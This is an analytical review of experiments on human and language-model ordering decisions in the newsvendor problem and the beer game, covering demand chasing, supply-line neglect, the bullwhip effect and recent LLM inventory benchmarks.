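A buyer who knows the range of demand learns nothing useful from the demand figures, but could still learn from profits which orders work well. Chance variation in profit makes this slow. At a cost of 3, an order of 225 earns on average about 113 francs more per round than an order of 150, but the standard deviation of a single round's profit is about 890 francs for the larger order and 580 for the smaller. A buyer who tried both would need about 360 rounds of each before the expected difference reached twice its standard error. Working out what the other order would have earned at the same demand cuts this to about 50 rounds, still far more than the 15 that Schweitzer and Cachon's students had at each cost.

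Bostian, Holt and Smith proposed a model of how people learn under these conditions in *Newsvendor "Pull-to-Center" Effect* (2008). The buyer in the model scores each possible order by the profit it made or would have made in past rounds, giving more weight to recent rounds and to the orders actually placed. The buyer then usually, but not always, picks an order with a high score. A buyer with a short memory chases demand, because the most profitable order in the last round would have been exactly the amount customers wanted. Recent demand also averages out near the middle of the range, so the same process helps explain the pull to centre.

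People order better with practice, but they improved only gradually over the 100 rounds in Bolton and Katok's *Learning by Doing in the Newsvendor Problem* (2008). They did better when they had to commit to one order for ten rounds at a time. This kept them from reacting to a single round's demand and let them judge each order by its average profit over ten rounds, which is about a third as noisy as the profit from one round.

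### Random orders can look like demand chasing

A common way to detect chasing is to compare each change in the order with the gap between the previous order and demand. If a buyer ordered 100 and demand was 180, raising the next order counts as a move toward demand and lowering it counts as a move away. Lau and Bearden pointed out in *Newsvendor Demand Chasing Revisited* (2013) that, under such measures, orders that merely vary at random will appear to chase demand.

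A buyer could ignore demand and toss a coin each round to choose between ordering 100 and 200 units. If demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300, about two thirds of this buyer's order changes will still be toward the latest demand figure. The buyer can only increase an order of 100, and demand is above 100 two times out of three. The buyer can only decrease an order of 200, and demand is below 200 about as often.

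The illusion is stronger after large errors. If the error was more than 100 units, demand must have been above 200 when the order was 100, and below 100 when the order was 200. Every change after such an error therefore goes toward demand, and the coin-tosser scores 100%.

This happens because the previous order is used to calculate both the last error and the next change in order. If that order was unusually low, demand was probably higher, and the next order probably will be too. For a buyer who picks orders at random, with every quantity in the range equally likely, the chance of moving toward demand is (1 + e)/2, where e is the size of the last error as a share of the range. This is about 53% after the smallest quarter of errors and 83% after the largest quarter. A rate that rises with the size of the error is therefore not in itself evidence that a buyer is chasing demand.

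A safer test correlates each order with the previous round's demand, leaving out the previous order. Random orders give a correlation of zero on average. But the correlation measures how consistently a buyer reacts, not by how much. A buyer who shifts the order by only one unit in perfect step with demand scores 1, so a study should also report the size of the reaction.

### Whether language models chase demand

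Liu and colleagues applied the vulnerable measure to GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B. They sorted the previous errors by size and counted how often the next order stayed the same, moved toward demand or moved away from it. The table shows the percentages for uniform demand after the largest quarter of errors.

| Buyer | Started at cost 9: unchanged / toward / away | Started at cost 3: unchanged / toward / away |
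|---|---|---|
| People | 72 / 17 / 12 | 59 / 38 / 4 |
| GPT-4 | 7 / 86 / 7 | 0 / 93 / 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 / 100 / 0 | 8 / 83 / 8 |
| LLaMA-8B | 0 / 69 / 31 | 8 / 75 / 17 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models amplify a human bias, but the clearest difference is that people mostly kept their orders the same while the models almost always changed theirs. When people did change an order after a large error, they moved it toward demand 58% of the time in the first sequence and 91% in the second, the same rate as GPT-4o's changes in that second sequence.

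The set-up may partly explain the models' frequent changes. A temperature of 1 produces random variation, which the measure wrongly counts as chasing. The prompt also showed only the last round, so the latest demand was the only actual demand figure the model saw. A person remembers earlier rounds and can see that a high figure often precedes a low one.

LLaMA-8B's results look much like random ordering. Its changes went toward demand about 45% of the time after small errors and between 69% and 82% of the time after large ones, close to the 53% and 83% expected from a buyer who orders at random. GPT-4's results are harder to explain by random ordering. After the smallest errors, 79% to 87% of its changes went toward demand, compared with about half expected from random orders. Its written explanations also described small deviations as "new trends". GPT-4o was inconsistent, with 93% of its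 changes going toward demand after small errors in one sequence and 12% in the other.

These percentages are probably based on few observations. Many entries are fourteenths, such as 7.1%, 85.7% and 92.9%, which suggests about 14 moves per cell. GPT-4 probably did chase demand, but we can't tell from the table how strongly, or whether it did so more than people do.

Zhao and colleagues used the safer correlation test on five models, including a later release of GPT-4o, and reached the opposite conclusion. They found much less chasing than among people, but they do not list the correlations. Their agents also had a record of past rounds, which may have made the latest figure less prominent. GPT-4o's average order was at or very near average demand. A buyer who keeps ordering the average does not chase demand, but that habit is weak evidence of good judgement.

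Feedback did little to improve the models' orders. Liu and colleagues fitted a trend to each model's distance from the best order over 15 rounds without the formula. For uniform demand, the distance grew in five of six cases, by up to 0.8 units a round for GPT-4 at a cost of 9. The exception was LLaMA-8B at the same cost, whose distance shrank by 0.4 units a round. Profits are so noisy that 15 rounds would be too few for trial and error to work anyway, so a model would have to improve by calculation.

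### A benchmark in which demand can shift

When the range of demand is fixed, the only mistake a buyer can make in responding to the latest figure is to react too much. *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, published in February 2026, introduced a benchmark called InventoryBench that also penalises reacting too little. Each of its 1,320 problems covers a single product over about a year of weekly decisions. Unsold stock carries over at a holding cost, and customers who find the shelf empty are lost. The buyer starts with five past demand figures and no stock.

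The researchers generated 720 of the problems from ten patterns of demand, including stable demand, sudden jumps, gradual trends and temporary spikes. The other 600 use 2019 sales of 200 products from the clothing chain H&M, with dates and product descriptions. Orders arrive immediately in a third of the problems and after four periods in another third. In the rest, each order takes one, two or three periods or never arrives, with equal probability, and nobody tells the buyer which orders are lost.

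The formula-based method is a base-stock policy with a limit on the size of any one order. It estimates the mean m and standard deviation s of demand from all the figures so far, and sets the target for a promised delivery time of L periods at

(1 + L)m + z·s·√(1 + L)

where z comes from the critical fractile. Because the method weights every past figure equally, it reacts very little to new ones. If demand doubles from 100 to 200 in period 16, the method's estimate ten periods later is still only about 133.

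The researchers compared the formula alone with a language model alone and with two ways of combining them. They scored each method by its profit as a share of what the seller would earn by serving every customer with no stock ever left over, counting losses as zero. The formula alone scored 0.445.

| Model | Model alone | Formula recommends, model decides | Model forecasts, formula orders |
|---|---|---|---|
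| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.494 | 0.538 | 0.501 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.459 | 0.514 | 0.493 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.460 | 0.461 | 0.458 |

For Gemini and Grok, the combination in which the model made the final decision performed best. GPT-5 Mini gained almost nothing from the recommendation, and the researchers suspect that the model tended to ignore it. All three are lighter, faster versions of their makers' models, so the scores are weak evidence of how the strongest systems would perform.

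Most of Gemini's advantage over the formula came from handling lost shipments rather than from better forecasts. In the problems where orders could be lost, Gemini with the formula's recommendation scored 0.385, compared with 0.154 for the formula alone. These problems make up a third of the benchmark but account for more than four fifths of the overall gain from 0.445 to 0.538. In one example, the formula recommended ordering nothing because it counted 936 units as on their way. Gemini cut that figure to 390 because several shipments were long overdue, and ordered 210 units.

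The problems with immediate delivery show most clearly how the methods handled demand, because they don't have to track orders in transit. The next table averages Gemini's results over the three cost settings for five of the generated patterns.

| Demand pattern | Formula alone | Model alone | Formula recommends, model decides | Model forecasts, formula orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.866 | 0.876 |
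| Seasonal cycle | 0.841 | 0.797 | 0.819 | 0.834 |
| Sudden increase | 0.847 | 0.877 | 0.894 | 0.899 |
| Sudden decrease | 0.772 | 0.778 | 0.802 | 0.843 |
| Rising trend | 0.709 | 0.855 | 0.870 | 0.868 |

The formula did best when demand was stable, and the model helped when demand moved steadily or jumped to a new level. Two published examples of Gemini's reasoning suggest why. In one, average demand jumped from 100 to 200, and the first figure after the jump was 273. Gemini described this figure as a possible outlier or a new regime, and raised its forecast to about 220 only after the next figure came in at 170.

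In one problem, demand had a stable average of 100 and a standard deviation of 25. After demand of 122, 121 and 145, Gemini inferred that the average had risen to 130 or more and forecast 145 to 150 for the next period. Demand over the next five periods was 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63. Demand of 145 or more should occur by chance about twice in 50 periods, so the 145 was weak evidence that the average had risen.

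The harness may have prolonged this mistake. Each decision was a separate call to the model, which could leave itself short notes about lasting changes in demand. Gemini recorded the imaginary shift in one of these notes, then over the following periods revised it to a fading spike. The instructions were to stay conservative and record only changes backed by evidence, but a standing request to report shifts may still encourage a model to see shifts that aren't there.

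Holding too much stock fits the model's weaker results alone on stable demand better than false alarms do, so false alarms are probably not the main cause. With immediate delivery, nearly all of its shortfall came from the problems with a critical fractile of 0.5, where it scored 0.619 against the formula's 0.778. At a fractile of 0.95, it scored 0.966 against 0.971. A buyer who chased noise in both directions would also run out of stock fairly often, which is expensive at the higher fractile and would have lowered the score there too.

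The researchers' own check supports this reading. Across the benchmark, Gemini working alone ended 74% of periods with stock left over when the fractile was 0.5, and 76% when it was 0.95. The formula's share rose from 47% to 60%. GPT-5 Mini held less stock than Gemini but responded almost as weakly to the fractile, with its share rising from 54% to 58%. The older models in the newsvendor problem also ordered nearly the same quantity whatever the cost, and these newer models seem to share that insensitivity.

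### Adding people to the decision

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* also reports a classroom experiment in which 69 participants played three problems based on H&M products (a swimsuit, a blazer and a pair of trousers), each with a different kind of help. In one version, participants saw the formula's recommendation and chose the order. In another, they also saw the model's recommendation and reasons. In the third, the model placed the orders and participants could give it written advice every four periods.

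Participants scored 0.466 with the formula's recommendation, while the formula alone scored 0.376 on the same problems. With the model's recommendation as well, participants scored 0.534, while the model given the formula's recommendation scored 0.482. People therefore improved on the recommendations in both cases. Adding written advice did not help, as the version with it scored only 0.464. Every participant received a recommendation, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have done unaided.

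In the version with both recommendations, participants often departed furthest from the model's order just after a spike in demand. If the range of demand were fixed, this would be chasing. But clothing sales shift with seasons and fashions, so some of these reactions were probably justified, and the participants' higher profits suggest that their changes helped overall. They also ordered more than the model in the later periods of the trousers problem, where a quarter of orders could disappear and the model sometimes failed to detect the losses.

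The researchers wanted to know whether a person working with the model did better than either the person or the model alone. Nobody played the same problem twice, so they compared the distributions of scores between groups. They estimate that at least 30% to 60% of people gained in this sense, depending on the problem. These minimums are less reliable than they sound, because each rests on the largest gap between two distributions, which cannot be negative and which chance tends to widen. With two groups of about 20 people, roughly the size here, chance alone would often produce a gap of 15 to 20 percentage points. The average individual gain was clearly positive in only one of the three problems.

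### The current leaderboard

InventoryBench's *Leaderboard* ranks methods by their average score over all 1,320 problems and is open to new entries. *SabreAgent* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own system with the ten public baselines, which are still the formula and the nine combinations of model and method from the original study. Gemini 3 Flash with the formula's recommendation has the highest score of the ten, 0.538. No method can average a perfect 1, because early customers cannot be served before the first delivery and some orders never arrive. Even with perfect knowledge of demand and deliveries, the highest possible average is 0.866.

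Liu, Huang and their coauthors at the Chinese retailer JD.com also calculated what a buyer could achieve with one fixed stock target per problem, chosen with hindsight. The fixed target scores 0.589, higher than any of the ten baselines. No real buyer could choose the target this way, but the result shows how much the baselines lose through poor targets and unnecessary changes. When delivery is immediate, however, eight of the ten baselines beat the fixed target.

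Their own system, SabreAgent, scored 0.631 without consulting a language model during operation. Its statistical software forecasts demand by combining simple methods, giving more weight to those that have recently predicted well, so how strongly it reacts to new demand depends partly on the data. Beforehand, a language model drew up a seasonal sales curve for each real product and proposed ordering rules for unreliable deliveries. These additions raised the score by only about 0.014, from 0.618. The development process used some overall results from the test problems, which may have raised the system's score slightly.

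The original comparison therefore understates how well a formula can perform. The InventoryBench formula weights old and new demand equally and cannot detect a lost order, two obvious weaknesses that a language model could correct. Liu and colleagues at JD.com tested whether a model could improve on the stronger system by letting DeepSeek-V4-Flash adjust that system's orders each period, within limits, on 124 of the problems. The adjustments raised the score by 0.010 on real products with unreliable deliveries but lowered it by 0.030 on real products with a fixed four-period delay.

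## Ignoring orders that are already on the way

Each round of the newsvendor problem starts afresh, so the buyer has no earlier orders to remember. In the beer game, goods take weeks to arrive, so a buyer with a half-empty shelf may already have ordered enough to fill it. Ordering the same goods again is one of the most expensive mistakes in the game, and people make it very consistently.

### How badly people play the beer game

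Sterman's 44 players were MIT students, from undergraduates to PhD candidates, and business executives, including senior managers of a large computer company. Their eleven teams spent $2,028 on average, which was 9.9 times the $204 benchmark and more than twice the $864 it would have cost to keep the opening stock throughout. Wholesalers and distributors did worst, at about 12 times their benchmark costs. Factories, which have a shorter delay that never varies, spent 7 times theirs.

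The games followed much the same course. After customers' purchases doubled from 4 to 8 cases a week, retailers ran low first, followed by wholesalers, distributors and factories, and each ordered more as its stock fell. The largest backlogs averaged 35 cases and usually came between weeks 20 and 25. The delayed goods then arrived together, and stocks climbed to an average peak of 40 cases a few weeks later. Peak weekly orders averaged 15 cases for retailers, 19 for wholesalers, 27 for distributors and 32 for factories, where the increase was 28 cases a week.

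After the game, Sterman asked players to sketch what they thought customers had bought. Most drew a wave that climbed to between 12 and 40 cases a week and then collapsed, and some refused to believe the real figures. Few suggested that their own orders had caused the swings. This makes it hard to learn from the game. Players who blame customers will try to forecast demand better, but even a perfect forecast won't stop them from reordering goods that are already on the way.

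### The ordering rule

To find out what the players were doing, Sterman fitted a rule to each player's orders:

order = expected demand + α(target − stock − β·supply line), or zero if the result is negative

Expected demand is the player's forecast of the next incoming order. In the fitted rules, it moved an average of 36% of the way toward the latest order each week. Stock means goods on hand minus any backlog. The expression in brackets is the shortfall the player perceives, and α is the share of it that the player tries to make up in one week. β is the share of the supply line that the player counts, so goods on the way count as fully as goods on hand when β = 1 and aren't counted until they arrive when β = 0. Orders can't fall below zero because players can't return beer.

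The average estimates were 0.26 for α and 0.34 for β, compared with 1 for both in the benchmark rule. On average, players corrected about a quarter of the perceived shortfall each week and counted about a third of the stock already on its way. Five of the 44 players counted more than two thirds of that stock, and nine had an estimated β of exactly zero. The fitted rules accounted for 71% of the variation in a typical player's orders.

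Sterman also ran the game with the fitted rules in place of the players, and costs fell by only about 5%. Most of the tenfold excess therefore came from the rule the players were following, and very little from their erratic changes from week to week.

### One retailer, worked by hand

The effect of β is easiest to see at a single stage. Suppose a retailer has 12 cases on the shelf and orders 4 a week from a wholesaler who never runs out. Each order arrives four weeks later. In week 5 customers start buying 8 cases a week, and the retailer immediately raises its forecast to 8. Let α be 1, so the retailer tries to make up the whole perceived shortfall every week.

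The target must match what the retailer counts, so it is 24 cases when β = 1 (12 on the shelf and 12 on the way) and 12 when β = 0 (only those on the shelf). The retailer orders 4 cases in week 4 in both versions, so they start from the same position. The table shows stock after the week's sales, with backlogs as negative numbers, and the supply line just before the retailer orders.

| Week | Stock (β = 1) | Supply line | Order | Stock (β = 0) | Supply line | Order |
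|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 6 | 4 | 20 | 8 | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| 7 | 0 | 24 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 20 |
| 8 | −4 | 28 | 8 | −4 | 48 | 24 |
| 9 | 0 | 24 | 8 | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 | 24 | 8 | 8 | 64 | 12 |
| 11 | 0 | 24 | 8 | 20 | 56 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 24 | 8 | 36 | 32 | 0 |
| 13 | 0 | 24 | 8 | 48 | 12 | 0 |
| 14 | 0 | 24 | 8 | 52 | 0 | 0 |

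In week 5 both versions of the retailer order 12 cases, 8 to replace sales and 4 to make up the shortfall. Their orders first differ in week 6, when the shelf is down to 4 cases. On top of replacing sales, the retailer who ignores the supply line orders another 8 cases to fill the shelf, although the extra cases ordered in week 5 are already coming. The same thing happens in weeks 7 and 8. Over the four weeks this retailer orders 72 cases, twice as many as the one who counts the supply line.

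None of this looks like a mistake at the time, because stock is the same in both versions until week 9. With β = 0, stock then reaches 52 cases in week 14, when nothing is on order. The retailer doesn't start ordering again until week 19, when stock is back down to 12 cases, so it runs out in week 21 and begins a second, larger wave. At the usual costs, the total for weeks 5 to 20 is $164 with β = 0 and $10 with β = 1.

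The example exaggerates what a typical person does, because its α is so high. For a retailer with a four-week delay and β = 0, the swings die out if α is below about 0.45 and grow if α is higher. Most of Sterman's players had an α below that level. Their caution partly offset their neglect of the supply line, but it also made them slow to correct a real shortage.

With the average human values, 0.26 and 0.34, the same retailer never orders more than 10.7 cases and never holds more than 10 after the jump. But its orders rise by 6.7 cases when incoming orders rise by only 4. If three more stages enlarged the rise in the same proportion, the factory's increase would be nearly eight times the customers', close to the seven times that Sterman measured. The match is partly luck, because real players' suppliers ran out of stock, which lengthened the delays and pushed even retailers' orders well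 past 10.7 cases. Still, a small error at each stage is enough to cause a large swing in the factory's orders.

Two factory players from the experiment show how much individuals differ. The one at a brewery called Grizzly had an α of 0.65 and a β of zero. A factory waits only three weeks for its beer, which raises the limit for α to about 0.62, and this player was just above it. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20 cases, the factory's rose to 50, and its stock later peaked at 69. The factory player at Suds had an α of 0.35 and a β of about 1. The distributor's orders there varied more, reaching 50 cases, but the factory's orders rose by less than the distributor's.

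### Neglect when everyone knows the demand

Some of the over-ordering by Sterman's players might have been a reasonable precaution against unknown demand. That reason did not apply to Croson and Donohue's players, who knew the range of demand throughout.

The bullwhip effect appeared anyway. Orders became more variable in 82% of the steps from one stage to the next, and the average variance rose from 10.7 for retailers to 58 for factories. The variance of customer demand was only about 7, based on the demand figures in *Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"* (Katok and Hyndman, 2023). Katok and Hyndman repeated the experiment with 484 students at two universities. Without shared stock data, the median variance of a player's orders was 20 at one university and 31 at the other, compared with 17 in the original. A few players at each university placed such enormous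 orders that the averages became almost meaningless.

Croson and Donohue measured attention to the supply line with a simpler method than Sterman's. For each player, they estimated how the order changed with stock, incoming orders, deliveries and goods on order. A player who fully counts the supply line orders one amount less for each extra case, whether it is on the shelf or on the way. On average, players ordered 2.4 fewer cases when they had ten extra on the shelf, but only 0.3 fewer when they had ten extra on the way. All 44 players gave the supply line less weight than stock, though the difference was tiny for a few, such as a distributor with weights of 0.24 for stock and 0.23 for the supply line. Only one player, a retailer with weights of 1.10 and 0.93, came close to the base-stock policy, in which both weights are 1.

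Neither experience nor seeing everyone's stock stopped most players from neglecting orders already on the way. In an informal session with members of a logistics managers' association, 15 of 16 players did so, even though many already knew the game. When the screen showed everyone's stock, 42 of 44 players still gave these orders too little weight.

However, the individual results suggest that this method may overstate the neglect. For 18 of the 44 players in the main condition, the estimated weight has the wrong sign, meaning that they ordered more when more was already coming. They probably did this out of habit rather than on purpose. The supply line consists of a player's own recent orders, so someone who changes orders slowly will place large orders when the supply line is already full. This inertia can look like a failure to count the supply line. It is unlikely to explain the whole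 pattern, but the difference between 2.4 and 0.3 probably isn't a precise measure of what people overlook.

The reasons people do this are less certain. Goods on the way cost nothing in the game and are less noticeable than an empty shelf. An order is also hard to connect with its delivery, because the goods arrive weeks later and a supplier who runs short sends a different amount from what the player ordered. Sterman suspected that the problem in real markets is aggregation, as when many developers each start a building without knowing what the others have begun. He did not think that real managers forget their own orders.

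A person's thinking style predicts some of the error. Moritz and Narayanan (2015) ran a four-stage game and linked neglect of the supply line to cognitive reflection, a trait that also helps explain newsvendor orders. Chains run by people with more cognitive reflection had lower costs, steadier orders and less amplification. This correlation between people doesn't show that asking an impulsive player to stop and think would help. One group of researchers has tried adding such a request to a language model's prompt.

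### AIM-Bench

Zhao and colleagues published AIM-Bench in August 2025 to test whether language models show human biases across several kinds of inventory problem. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-72B. Newer models have long since overtaken all five.

The benchmark has five environments. The first is the newsvendor problem. In the second, a single shop orders repeatedly while both demand and delivery times vary. The third is the beer game. In the fourth, a central warehouse supplies several small ones, which can also buy directly from the manufacturer. In the fifth, buyers choose between a normal supplier and a faster, more expensive one.

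The table shows average cost per period in the four environments that involve repeated ordering. Costs are comparable only within a column.

| Model | Beer game | Single shop | Warehouse network | Two suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20.7 | 332 | 879 | 657 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.7 | 794 | 1,048 | 1,007 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 30.4 | 542 | 1,549 | 773 |
| GPT-4o | 15.1 | 1,090 | 1,498 | 1,376 |
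| Qwen-2.5-72B | 21.3 | 649 | 1,779 | 1,039 |

GPT-4.1 had the lowest costs in three of the four environments but came third in the beer game, where GPT-4o did well. Zhao and colleagues suggest that uncertain delivery times are harder for models than uncertain quantities, but this is only a guess because the environments differ in many other ways.

For the single shop, Zhao and colleagues also measured how far each model's orders were from the best ones, which they calculated afterwards from the demand that actually occurred. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. GPT-4.1 scored 467 and Qwen 608, although the two ran out of stock equally often. They conclude that distance is more informative than results, but their cost figures, 332 and 649, separate the two models just as clearly.

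Distance from a hindsight optimum has other drawbacks. Even a perfect buyer would score above zero because nobody knows future demand, and squaring the distances lets one extreme order dominate the total. The published formula also appears to contain an error, since the best order rises with the holding cost when it should fall. Swapping the holding and shortage costs in the numerator would correct this. If the software has the same error, the distances are measured from the wrong orders.

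The paper's headline finding, according to its introduction, is that GPT-4.1 and Gemini overcame the newsvendor bias but did poorly against the bullwhip effect. The detailed results fully support this only for Gemini. On a scale where 0 means placing the best order and 1 means ordering average demand, Gemini scored 0 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.405. Schweitzer and Cachon's students would score 0.64 for a high-margin product, so GPT-4.1 had a weaker version of the human bias. Qwen scored 0.7, GPT-4o about 1, and DeepSeek 1.375, which puts DeepSeek's orders on the wrong side of average demand. However, the graphed results are for a high-margin product, and a model that orders a lot whatever the margin would also do well there.

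In the beer game, Gemini had the worst bullwhip effect of the five, with ratios of 19 and 29. The ratio is the standard deviation of orders placed divided by that of orders received. In Croson and Donohue's experiment with people, it was 1.2 to 1.5 between neighbouring stages. This measure exaggerates the gap when incoming orders hardly vary, because it then divides by a number close to zero.

An agent that orders well in the newsvendor problem may still play the beer game badly, because only the beer game requires it to keep track of the orders it has already placed.

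It is unclear whether the models in AIM-Bench lost track of orders already on the way, because Zhao and colleagues did not measure attention to the supply line. They attributed the bullwhip effect to overestimated demand, which is hard to reconcile with their stock figures. On average, all five models held about half a period's demand or less in the beer game, and GPT-4o held none. A chain that overestimates demand should have beer left over, at least after the first wave. The table also gives stockout rates of between 1.59 and 2.91 for this game, but a share of periods cannot exceed 1. The beer-game results are best read as evidence that these models' orders were unstable, and they give little indication of why.

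Prompted reflection did help with the newsvendor problem. Zhao and colleagues wrote a prompt meant to imitate slow, deliberate thinking, and it lowered Qwen's anchoring score from 0.70 to 0.26. When they described the same task as avoiding lost profit instead of earning profit, the prompt lowered the score from 0.74 to 0.25. The new description alone did not reverse the models' attitude to risk, although such a change often does in people. The researchers did not try the reflection prompt on the beer game, but they did test shared information there, and it reduced the bullwhip effect.

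### Do language models ignore the supply line?

*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, April 2026) is the closest anyone has come to repeating Sterman's analysis on models. The researchers had models play 20 rounds of the beer game with demand between 0 and 8, and ran each combination of models 32 times. They compared two ordinary models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, with two that reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. They then applied Croson and Donohue's calculation to the orders.

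In every condition, including teams made up entirely of GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1, significantly more than half of the agents gave the supply line less weight than stock. A fixed ordering rule that subtracts all incoming shipments passed the same test, so the result isn't just an artifact of the calculation.

Jiang and colleagues report the significance levels but not the weights themselves. With 128 agents in a condition, about 82 with estimates in the same direction would be enough to reach the level they report. The neglect could therefore be slight or nearly total, and could occur in fewer than two thirds of the agents or in all of them. Each estimate also rests on 20 rounds, compared with the 46 that Croson and Donohue used, and there is the same difficulty in separating inertia from a failure to count orders already on the way.

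The prompts raise a further doubt because they tell each agent to decide from its own "demand, inventory, backlog, and arriving deliveries", which need not include orders that the supplier has yet to ship. The published prompts also don't give the distribution of demand. Croson and Donohue's players had that information on the board in front of them. A model without it has some reason to treat a run of large orders as new information about demand, and it behaves more like Sterman's players than like players who know the demand distribution.

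Teams of reasoning models spent less than teams of non-reasoning models from the same developer. Without shared stock data, DeepSeek-R1 teams spent $487 on average and DeepSeek-V3 teams $751, while GPT-5 teams spent $567 and GPT-4.1 teams $642. If each member ordered exactly the amount ordered from them, a team would spend roughly $480, assuming the usual 4 cases at each step of the delays at the start. Only the DeepSeek-R1 teams came near that figure, and a team could spend considerably less by also running down its opening stock.

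The system from Duan and colleagues, in which separate software calculates the orders, had costs 26.8% lower than a language model that placed orders itself when deliveries took a day. The gap grew to 33.8% when deliveries took a week. They attribute the wider gap to stock "hidden" in transit, which the software tracks explicitly. But a longer delay also makes the right amount of spare stock harder to judge, so the wider gap is weak evidence that the model ignores orders already on the way. A more informative result is that giving the model complete information about the problem did not significantly improve its results, so the difficulty seems to lie in the calculation rather than in finding out the facts.

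In one case in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, by contrast, Gemini 3 Flash did take its supply line into account. It cut an inflated figure for goods in transit because several shipments were overdue. However, the formula's recommendation had given it that figure.

Recent agents in longer simulations make cruder mistakes in tracking goods. *AutoVend* (2026), in which agents operate vending machines from a central warehouse, describes a run where Moonshot's Kimi K3 tried to restock seven sites while an order was still in transit. It had seen that the warehouse held 4,701 units but had not checked which products they were, and all 49 of its requests failed. In another run, the same model bought an identical bundle of 21 products six times within about five weeks. The last bundle included 80 units of a product when the warehouse already held 2,158 of them. Under Sterman's rule, this second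 mistake would not count as neglect of the supply line, because the overlooked goods had already arrived. These are single episodes, and *AutoVend* does not report how common they are.

### What a fitted rule would show

No study of language models has reported values of α and β to compare with Sterman's 0.26 and 0.34. These values matter because several faults can produce the same bullwhip effect, so the bullwhip ratio alone isn't enough to identify the cause. An agent may forget orders it has already placed (a low β), overreact to shortages (a high α combined with a β below 1), revise its forecast too readily, or keep raising its target to avoid running out. Overestimated demand, which is Zhao and colleagues' explanation, would appear in the forecast or the target, while Jiang and colleagues' explanation would appear in β.

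The remedies differ too. A model with a low β might need only one more line in its prompt, giving the total on order, while a model that overreacts or revises its forecasts too readily would need a different fix. And α could matter more for models than it has for people. People's caution in ordering limits the damage when they overlook orders already on the way. An agent that immediately orders enough to cover every shortage in full would do much worse than a person with the same β, as the retailer in the table did.

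A low β would not necessarily be due to the model, because some prompts, such as the retailer prompt from Long and colleagues, have a fixed line for only the last order. Anyone estimating β would have to report what the harness showed the model.

The estimate would be easier to make in some existing set-ups, such as the beer game in *EnterpriseBench* (2026). There, the language model plays the retailer and fixed equations determine the orders for the other three stages, so no other model's mistakes affect the deliveries it receives. Customers' purchases jump from 100 to 400 units in week 2 of 25.

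Researchers can also test models more directly than Sterman could test people. They can present the same week of the same game many times, changing only the number of cases on the way, and measure how much the average order falls. Changing only the number of cases on the shelf gives α, and dividing the first response by the second gives β. Because the agent's past stays fixed, inertia cannot distort the result. This test would be impractical with people, who would notice the repetition and remember their previous orders.

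## Distrust between supply chain partners and the effect of shared information

A beer-game player who orders too much may have overlooked goods already on the way, or may be guarding against other players' mistakes. A distributor, for example, has good reason to want spare stock if the wholesaler might panic and order 40 cases next week. Researchers call this uncertainty about what the rest of the chain will do "coordination risk." Both causes lead to large orders, so an experimenter has to remove one to tell them apart.

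### When ordering extra is reasonable

At the usual rates, a spare case costs $0.50 in a week when nobody needs it and saves $1.00 in a week when it fills an order that would otherwise wait. It is worth holding if the chance of needing it in a given week is more than one in three. The player should therefore hold enough stock to meet all orders with probability 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds, which is the newsvendor's critical fractile again.

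However, a player can only get a spare case by ordering it, which can be expensive for everyone else. Suppose customers buy exactly 4 cases a week, every stage receives and ships 4, and nobody holds any stock. One week the retailer orders 5. The wholesaler has only 4 to send, so it owes the retailer a case and orders an extra one from the distributor. The distributor and the factory are also short. Even if all three respond perfectly, the factory owes the case for 3 weeks, the distributor for 7 and the wholesaler for 11. The retailer receives its spare case 15 weeks after ordering it, and the order costs the other three stages $21 in total.

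If the wholesaler takes the larger order as a sign of trouble and orders extra itself, the distributor receives an even larger unexpected order. One player's precaution then causes the erratic ordering that the others feared.

### Swings without any change in demand

Croson, Donohue and colleagues (2014), in *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, created this situation in the laboratory. Customers bought 4 cases every week. Every player's screen showed this, and a quiz confirmed that they all understood it. Each stage started with no stock and 4 cases at each step of the delays, so if every player had ordered 4 cases every week, the team would have paid nothing. The 160 participants, mostly undergraduates, played one of four versions for 48 weeks.

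In the basic version, no team kept its orders close to 4 cases a week. Even without the two most extreme teams, the factories' highest weekly orders averaged 215 cases, and the median team cost was $9,151. Several players wrote afterwards that they knew ordering 4 was best but did not trust their teammates to do it. One factory player complained that teammates' orders would jump "from 6 to 200 and back to 4".

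In the second version, the researchers announced the best ordering rule to everyone. In the third, they also replaced three of the four players with programs that followed the rule, and told the remaining player this. The fourth was the basic version with 12 cases of stock at each stage. The table uses the terms of Sterman's ordering rule, in which α is the share of a perceived shortage that a player orders each week and β is the share of the supply line that the player counts.

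| Version | Median standard deviation of orders | Median α | Median β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 15.7 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Best rule announced | 5.4 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Rule announced, partners automated | 1.7 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Basic, with 12 cases of stock | 3.8 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

The 1.7 is not directly comparable with the 15.7, because people with automated partners never receive an erratic order. Retailers are a fairer comparison, since their customers always buy 4. The retailers' median was 3.9 in the basic version and 2.5 with the rule announced, and the gap between 2.5 and 1.7 could be due to chance.

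Players with automated partners had nothing to guard against, yet 69% of them ordered something other than 4 before anything had gone wrong, compared with 72% in the basic version and 75% with the rule announced. Unless players doubted what the experimenters told them, distrust cannot be the main reason for the first wrong order. Players also neglected the supply line in every version.

Distrust may have more influence on how players react once they run short. The values of α were lower in the other three versions, although none of the differences quite reached statistical significance. In a simulation with the median values from the basic version, lowering α from 0.47 to 0.28 reduced the factory's first peak from 16 cases to 10 and the team's cost from $1,650 to $1,332. But even $1,650 is less than a fifth of the median real team's cost, so most of that cost must have come from players far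 from the median or from a reaction that the rule leaves out.

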